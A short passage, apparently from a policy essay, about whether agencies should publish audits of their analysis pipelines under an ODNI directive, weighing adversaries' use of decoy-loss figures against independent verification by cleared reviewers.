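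Agencies may well have run such tests in secret. ODNI's directive requires agencies to let their own staff review the audits, but does not require them to publish the audits. Some secrecy is justified because an adversary could use a published figure for useful items lost per thousand decoys to work out how large a flood to send. An agency could still let a cleared outside reviewer rerun the test and publish whether the pipeline met a target set in advance, without publishing the target.
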